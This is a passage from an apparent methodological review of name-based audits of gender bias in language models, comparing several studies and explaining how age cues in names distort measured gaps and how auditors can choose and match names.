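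The two methods mostly agree on the direction of the gaps but often disagree on which models have a gap. The table lists the models with a difference significant at the 5% level under the basic prompt. It leaves out GPT-4, which Gerszberg and colleagues tested only with pronouns.

| Question | Significant with gendered names | Significant with pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Hire? | GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 13B | Gemini, LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 2 70B |
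| How qualified? | Gemini, LLaMA 2 7B | Gemini |
| How much pay? | LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 2 70B | GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 2 70B, Mistral |

The pronoun and name methods agree in 11 of the 18 comparisons (six models, three questions each). Some of the disagreements are slight. For hiring by LLaMA 2 70B, the p-value was 0.047 with pronouns and 0.128 with names, and the same underlying gap could easily produce both values. The hiring test with pronouns also seems to have included the "they/them" applicants, so it doesn't exactly match the test with names.

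The results with names and with pronouns differ more systematically on pay. Three models showed a significant pay difference only with pronouns, and for LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral the pay differences were about twice as large with pronouns as with names. Perhaps a stated gender affected the models' output more than one they had to infer. The pronouns themselves may also have had an effect, since few résumés include them.

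Gerszberg and colleagues summarized bias as one minus the p-value, averaged over pairs of genders. This score is hard to interpret because a p-value depends on the number of queries as well as the size of the pay gap. With enough queries, a trivial gap would score close to 1.

Neither set of names fully removes cues about age. Gerszberg and colleagues took both gendered lists from the same decade, which is better than mixing decades at random. But the men's list includes James, John, William and David, which were also common among men born much earlier, so a James could be 25 or 75. The women's list includes Madison, which hardly any girls received before 1985, so a Madison is almost certainly under 45. The men's list may therefore suggest older applicants on average, even though all 50 names were popular in the 2000s.

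The pronoun method pairs each neutral name with every pronoun, but the pronoun may still change the applicant's apparent age along with their gender. Gerszberg and colleagues chose the neutral names from pooled records going back to 1910, so the list includes Leslie, Tracy and Marion. Leslie changed from a boys' name to a girls' name, so a Leslie who uses "he" is likely to be older than one who uses "she", and the model may have learned this. Dates on the résumé should limit the effect, and it should be smaller for names such as Casey, which were given to boys and girls in the same years.

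The results are also old. The paper appeared in April 2026, but it draws on a 2024 master's thesis, and the models date from 2023 and early 2024.

### Other ways to indicate gender

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with other cues in 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked for advice on whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether something that had happened to the user was illegal. The correct answer never depended on the user's gender or race. The researchers indicated these traits in several ways:

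- a note giving the user's first name, taken from one of three published lists
- a note stating the user's gender, race or both
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person of that gender and race
- for race only, a translation of the prompt into African American Vernacular English

They tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then calculated the correlation of these shifts between two cues for the same group. A correlation of 1 would mean the two cues had the same pattern of effects across prompts.

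For race, Tonneau and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.99 between two different lists of names for the same group, about 0.84 between names and stated identity, and about 0.7 between earlier conversations and the other kinds of cue. They found similar patterns for gender.

The 0.99 correlation can't show that two lists of names would give an auditor the same gender gap, because the gap is a small difference between two large and nearly identical shifts. The correlation between Black and White names was also about 0.99, so the models were mostly reacting to the presence of a name, whichever group it suggested.

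The direction of the gender gap depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue produced a clear gap favoring women while another produced a clear gap favoring men. An auditor who used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues on the gap's direction 22.6% of the time.

For gender, names never contradicted the majority of cues. This is only somewhat encouraging, because the three name lists made up about half of the six or seven cues in each comparison and so largely determined the majority. The gaps were also small, and when the true gap is close to zero, a slight change in method can reverse its sign. For legal advice from LLaMA-3.1, the ratio of women's to men's favorable answers ranged from 0.990 to 1.032 across cues, and for health advice from GPT-5.2 it ranged from 0.985 to 1.001.

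Tonneau and colleagues also tested how the models interpreted the cues, although only for race. They gave each model the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or "Unknown". When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 99.3% of the time. When the prompt contained only a name typical of Black Americans, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for between 8.6% and 35.6% of prompts, depending on the list of names, and OLMo2 never answered "Black". First names indicate gender much more clearly than race, so the figures for gender would probably be higher.

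The race a model inferred also predicted its advice better than the race the researchers intended the name to signal. With other factors held constant, GPT-5.2 recommended a salary about $1,240 higher when it inferred that the user was Black instead of White. The intended race made a difference of only about $240. If gender works the same way, an auditor needs to know which gender the model infers from each name, and the reference table can't show that.

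The researchers chose names for how strongly they indicate race and gender, and the lists mix generations. One list of White women's names includes both Phyllis and Katelyn, and another includes both Suellen and Oakleigh. If the men's names suggested older people than the women's names did, that age difference could have produced part of a gender gap. The measured gaps were so small, however, that this effect can't have been large unless it offset a real gender gap.

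### When older names compete with younger ones

The name-choice experiment by Bhetwal and colleagues shows how far age could distort a comparison between women and men. The five models made 300,000 choices between two names to fill a blank in a sentence, such as one about someone's 45th birthday. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the trials paired names of the same gender from different decades, and the other half paired names of different genders from the same decade.

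This design separates gender from age. To see what would happen if an auditor confused the two, we can add the two coefficients that Bhetwal and colleagues estimated. For Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, the coefficient was −0.44 for a man's name and +0.64 for an older name. These are log-odds, so a negative number means the model tends to choose the other name. Between names of the same generation, Phi-3.5 favors the woman's name. If the man's name is from the 1980s and the woman's from the 2010s, the sum is +0.21, and the model appears to favor men.

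| Model | Same decade | Older men's names, younger women's names | Younger men's names, older women's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −0.44 | +0.21 | −1.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.49 | −0.17 | −0.81 |
| Llama | −0.25 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.58 | −0.24 | −0.92 |
| Mistral | −0.79 | −0.45 | −1.14 |

Phi-3.5 is the only model whose apparent preference for women's names reverses completely when older men's names are paired with younger women's names. For three of the others, this pairing hides about 40% to 65% of the preference. Llama slightly preferred younger names, so the pairing makes its preference for women's names look larger.

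The sums assume that gender and age are on the same scale, which the paper doesn't define. When Bhetwal and colleagues converted the coefficients into odds, they left the one for gender unchanged but roughly doubled the ones for age. Doubling would make sense if swapping the two names counted as a change of two units, but then they should have doubled the gender coefficient too. If both variables run from 0 to 1, the sums in the table are right for a pair with the largest possible age difference. Phi-3.5's preference would reverse only if the age difference were at least 0.68 on that scale, and many names were popular in both decades, which would make the difference smaller.

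The sums are also valid only if the effects of gender and age are additive. No trial compared an older man's name with a younger woman's, so the experiment can't confirm that they are.

The reversal would be hard to notice with Phi-3.5 because the model nearly always chose whichever name came first. It would pick the man's name roughly 48% of the time when the names came from the same decade and roughly 51% when the man's name was older. This three-point shift still matters because the gaps that auditors find in hiring tests are often no larger.

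Age should usually affect a résumé audit less than it affected this one. Many of the sentences here described events tied to age, such as starting high school or attending a 20-year reunion, so there was often a good reason for an older name to fit better. Auditors would also have little reason to give experienced job applicants the names of people born in the 2010s, who are at most 16 in 2026.

The paper is inconsistent about which models it covers. Its abstract mentions six, but its tables list five. The settings table includes Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, while the results table has Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Phi-3.5, the model whose result reverses, is in both tables.

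### Did the names cause ChatGPT's age gap?

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that ChatGPT links gender with age. They asked it to write 20 résumés for each combination of occupation and name, using 54 occupations, 16 women's names and 16 men's names, for a total of 34,560 résumés. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later, and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

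If the women's names were more recent than the men's, ChatGPT could have been right to make the women younger. Guilbeault and colleagues tried to rule this out by using names from an earlier audit that were as similar as possible in popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and perceived age group. Perceived age is the right thing to match if the model judges age from names much as people do. But the gap to explain is only 1.6 years, and an age group can cover many years, so two lists matched by age group could still differ by a year or two in their bearers' average year of birth.

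In a second test, the researchers had ChatGPT generate each applicant's name and state their gender. In those roughly 2,500 résumés, the men were 1.3 years older than the women, a gap nearly as large as in the first test. The researchers' choice of names can't explain this gap, so most of the original one probably comes from ChatGPT's associations with gender.

Matching the names doesn't guarantee that the applicants will seem the same age. Whether this is a problem depends on the audit's purpose. If a model rates women lower because it infers that they have less experience, a firm that uses the model should know about it. If the auditor wants to measure the effect of gender separately from age, the résumés should include graduation years and dates of employment, which leave less for the model to infer.

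Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or 0.8 points over 20 years. The analysis held the applicant's name constant, so a general preference for certain names can't explain the result. Young women scored higher than young men, but older men scored highest of all. An audit that used only young applicants would have found a bias in favor of women and missed the advantage for older men.

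### An early test of names from every generation

In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019) tested five programs for named entity recognition, which finds people, places and organizations in a text. They took each year's names from US records for 1880 to 2018, put them into simple sentences such as "Charlotte is a person", and counted how often the programs failed to identify the name as a person.

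They weighted each mistake by the number of babies with the name:

error rate for girls = girls whose names the program missed / all girls born that year

With this weighting, all five programs missed girls' names more often than boys'. One of them, Flair, labeled Charlotte as a place, although parents gave the name to 12,940 girls in 2018. It made the same mistake with Madison and Victoria. Boys' names such as Jordan caused errors too, but fewer babies had those names.

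The method avoids the problem of names like Leslie, whose gender changed over time, because it takes each name's weight from a single year and sex. For example, Madison counts only toward the boys' error rate in years when only boys received it, and mostly toward the girls' rate in recent years.

The researchers suggested that the training data was partly to blame. Girls' names made up 62% of the different names in the US records but only 42% of those in two widely used training datasets. Newer versions did not always help, and one update to a program called spaCy raised the error rate twice as much for girls' names as for boys'. The programs are long out of date, but the study shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that software reads a name as intended.

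### Objections to using names

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that researchers should not use names to infer anyone's identity. Their main objection is that nobody can know how often the inferred labels are wrong without asking the people concerned. Errors mainly affect already disadvantaged people, especially those who are transgender or non-binary, and a wrong label can harm them even if the average error rate is low. Gautam and colleagues do not accept that measuring fairness justifies this harm.

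These arguments apply mainly to record audits. Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to study which concepts a model associates with a name, or to show that a model links Marius with the pronoun "he". They call it "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people with gendered names, as a name-substitution audit does. Their reservation is that sorting names into female and male reinforces the idea that a name determines a person's gender.

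An auditor can reply that recruiters and language models already make this connection, and that measuring its effects is not the same as endorsing it. It is accurate to report that the model gave lower scores to résumés with names such as Emily, but reporting that it gave lower scores to women goes beyond what the test can show, because real women's résumés differ from men's in other ways.

A list of women's and men's names also leaves out non-binary applicants. Audits can include them by stating pronouns. In a study by Gerszberg and colleagues, applicants with "they/them" pronouns generally got the highest ratings for qualifications, but the models showed no consistent pattern in hiring them. Stating pronouns is probably a better test than looking for a "non-binary name", since few names indicate a non-binary identity.

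A more practical objection is that names carry information besides gender. Gautam and colleagues give the example of Kevin, which people in Germany associate with a lower social class. If an auditor chose several such names for men and none for women, the measured gender difference would include any effect of class. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing more names and choosing them carefully.

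For record audits, one reply is that what inferring gender from names reveals can outweigh the harm of misgendering people. Gautam and colleagues attribute this view to Mohammad (2020), who acknowledged that harm and used names to study gender gaps in research on language technology. Asking people their gender is clearly better where possible, but American car lenders mostly can't. A lender that also refused to use names would have little chance of finding out that it was charging women more. Using names seems justified in that case, provided the lender publishes only totals and never uses the labels to make decisions about individual borrowers.

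### How to choose the names

Language models learn from text about people of all ages, so auditors should use names that have stayed with one gender, not just names that are clearly female today. They could require at least 98% of a name's bearers to have the same gender in every decade since 1950. Elizabeth and William would easily pass, but Leslie would fail, as would many names that look safe in recent records. The women's list that Gerszberg and colleagues used includes Ashley, Madison, Taylor and Lauren, all of which changed gender. Most models today probably treat Ashley and Madison as female, but both names are easy to replace.

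**Match the ages that the names suggest.** Taking both lists from the most popular names of one decade doesn't achieve this, because some names stay popular for a century and others for ten years. A better method is to calculate the average birth year of everyone of working age with the name:

average birth year = sum of (year × bearers born that year) / sum of bearers

The auditor can then pair each woman's name with a man's name that has a similar average birth year and is about equally common. The spread of birth years should be similar too, since a name that was popular for 50 years and one that was popular for five can have the same average. The names should also fit the applicant's likely age. Names from the 1980s, for example, suit an applicant who finished college in 2010.

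Repeating the test with names and résumés from two or three generations can help auditors catch patterns like the one in ChatGPT's scores, where young women scored higher than young men but older men scored highest.

**Use many names.** Each name has quirks that have nothing to do with gender, such as a famous bearer. If the auditor uses only Emily and Greg, there is no way to tell whether the model reacted to gender or to something else about those names. Suppose each name's quirks typically move its score up or down by 2 points. With n names in each list, they will typically move the measured gap by 2 × √(2/n) points:

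| Names in each list | Typical error in the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points |
| 25 | 0.6 points |
| 50 | 0.4 points |

Adding more résumés does not reduce this error, because they reuse the same names. A standard significance test that treats every résumé as independent will therefore make the result look far more certain than it is. The auditor should calculate one average per name, then compare the averages for the 25 women's names with those for the 25 men's names.

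Before looking at any scores, the auditor should ask the model for each applicant's likely gender and decade of birth, using the same résumés as in the audit. The auditor should drop any name that the model often assigns to the other gender. If the model gives the men earlier birth decades than the women, the auditor should swap some names and test again. Gerszberg and colleagues did a partial check by plotting one Google model's representations of the names. The women's and men's names formed separate groups, while the neutral names were scattered. But they did not audit that model, and the check did not cover age.

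Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to a direct question may not match what influences its decisions. An auditor can also check by having the model write a résumé for each name, as Guilbeault and colleagues did, and noting the pronouns and graduation year. If the two checks agree, the auditor can be more confident in the list of names.

**Versions of a prompt or résumé with no name, or with a stated gender, help explain a gap between women's and men's scores.** *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with gendered names to identical ones with no name. Some models scored a résumé lower when it had either a man's or a woman's name, and others scored it higher. DeepSeek raised its score for one résumé only when the name was a woman's. A nameless version shows whether a model raises scores for one group or lowers them for the other, which comparing women with men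 can't show. A version with a stated gender shows whether the result depends on using names.

Audits should measure how often a model's answers change when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared this variation with the differences between patients. They cite an audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical program chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If changing a name from Susan to Robert alters 9% of such a program's decisions, the name probably had little or no effect.

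Young and Matthews indicated race and sex with either a label or a name, and used two names for each group. In their larger study, of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This is good evidence against large differences in how the models rated pain. The evidence is weaker for opioid decisions, where their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

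Young and Matthews report that Vohra and Ravikiran found that switching a model between rating applicants and ranking them had effects about as large as the demographic differences they were testing for. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction. Auditors should therefore use the same question that the firm asks its system. They should also publish the average score for each name, so that readers can see whether a few unusual names produced any gap between groups.
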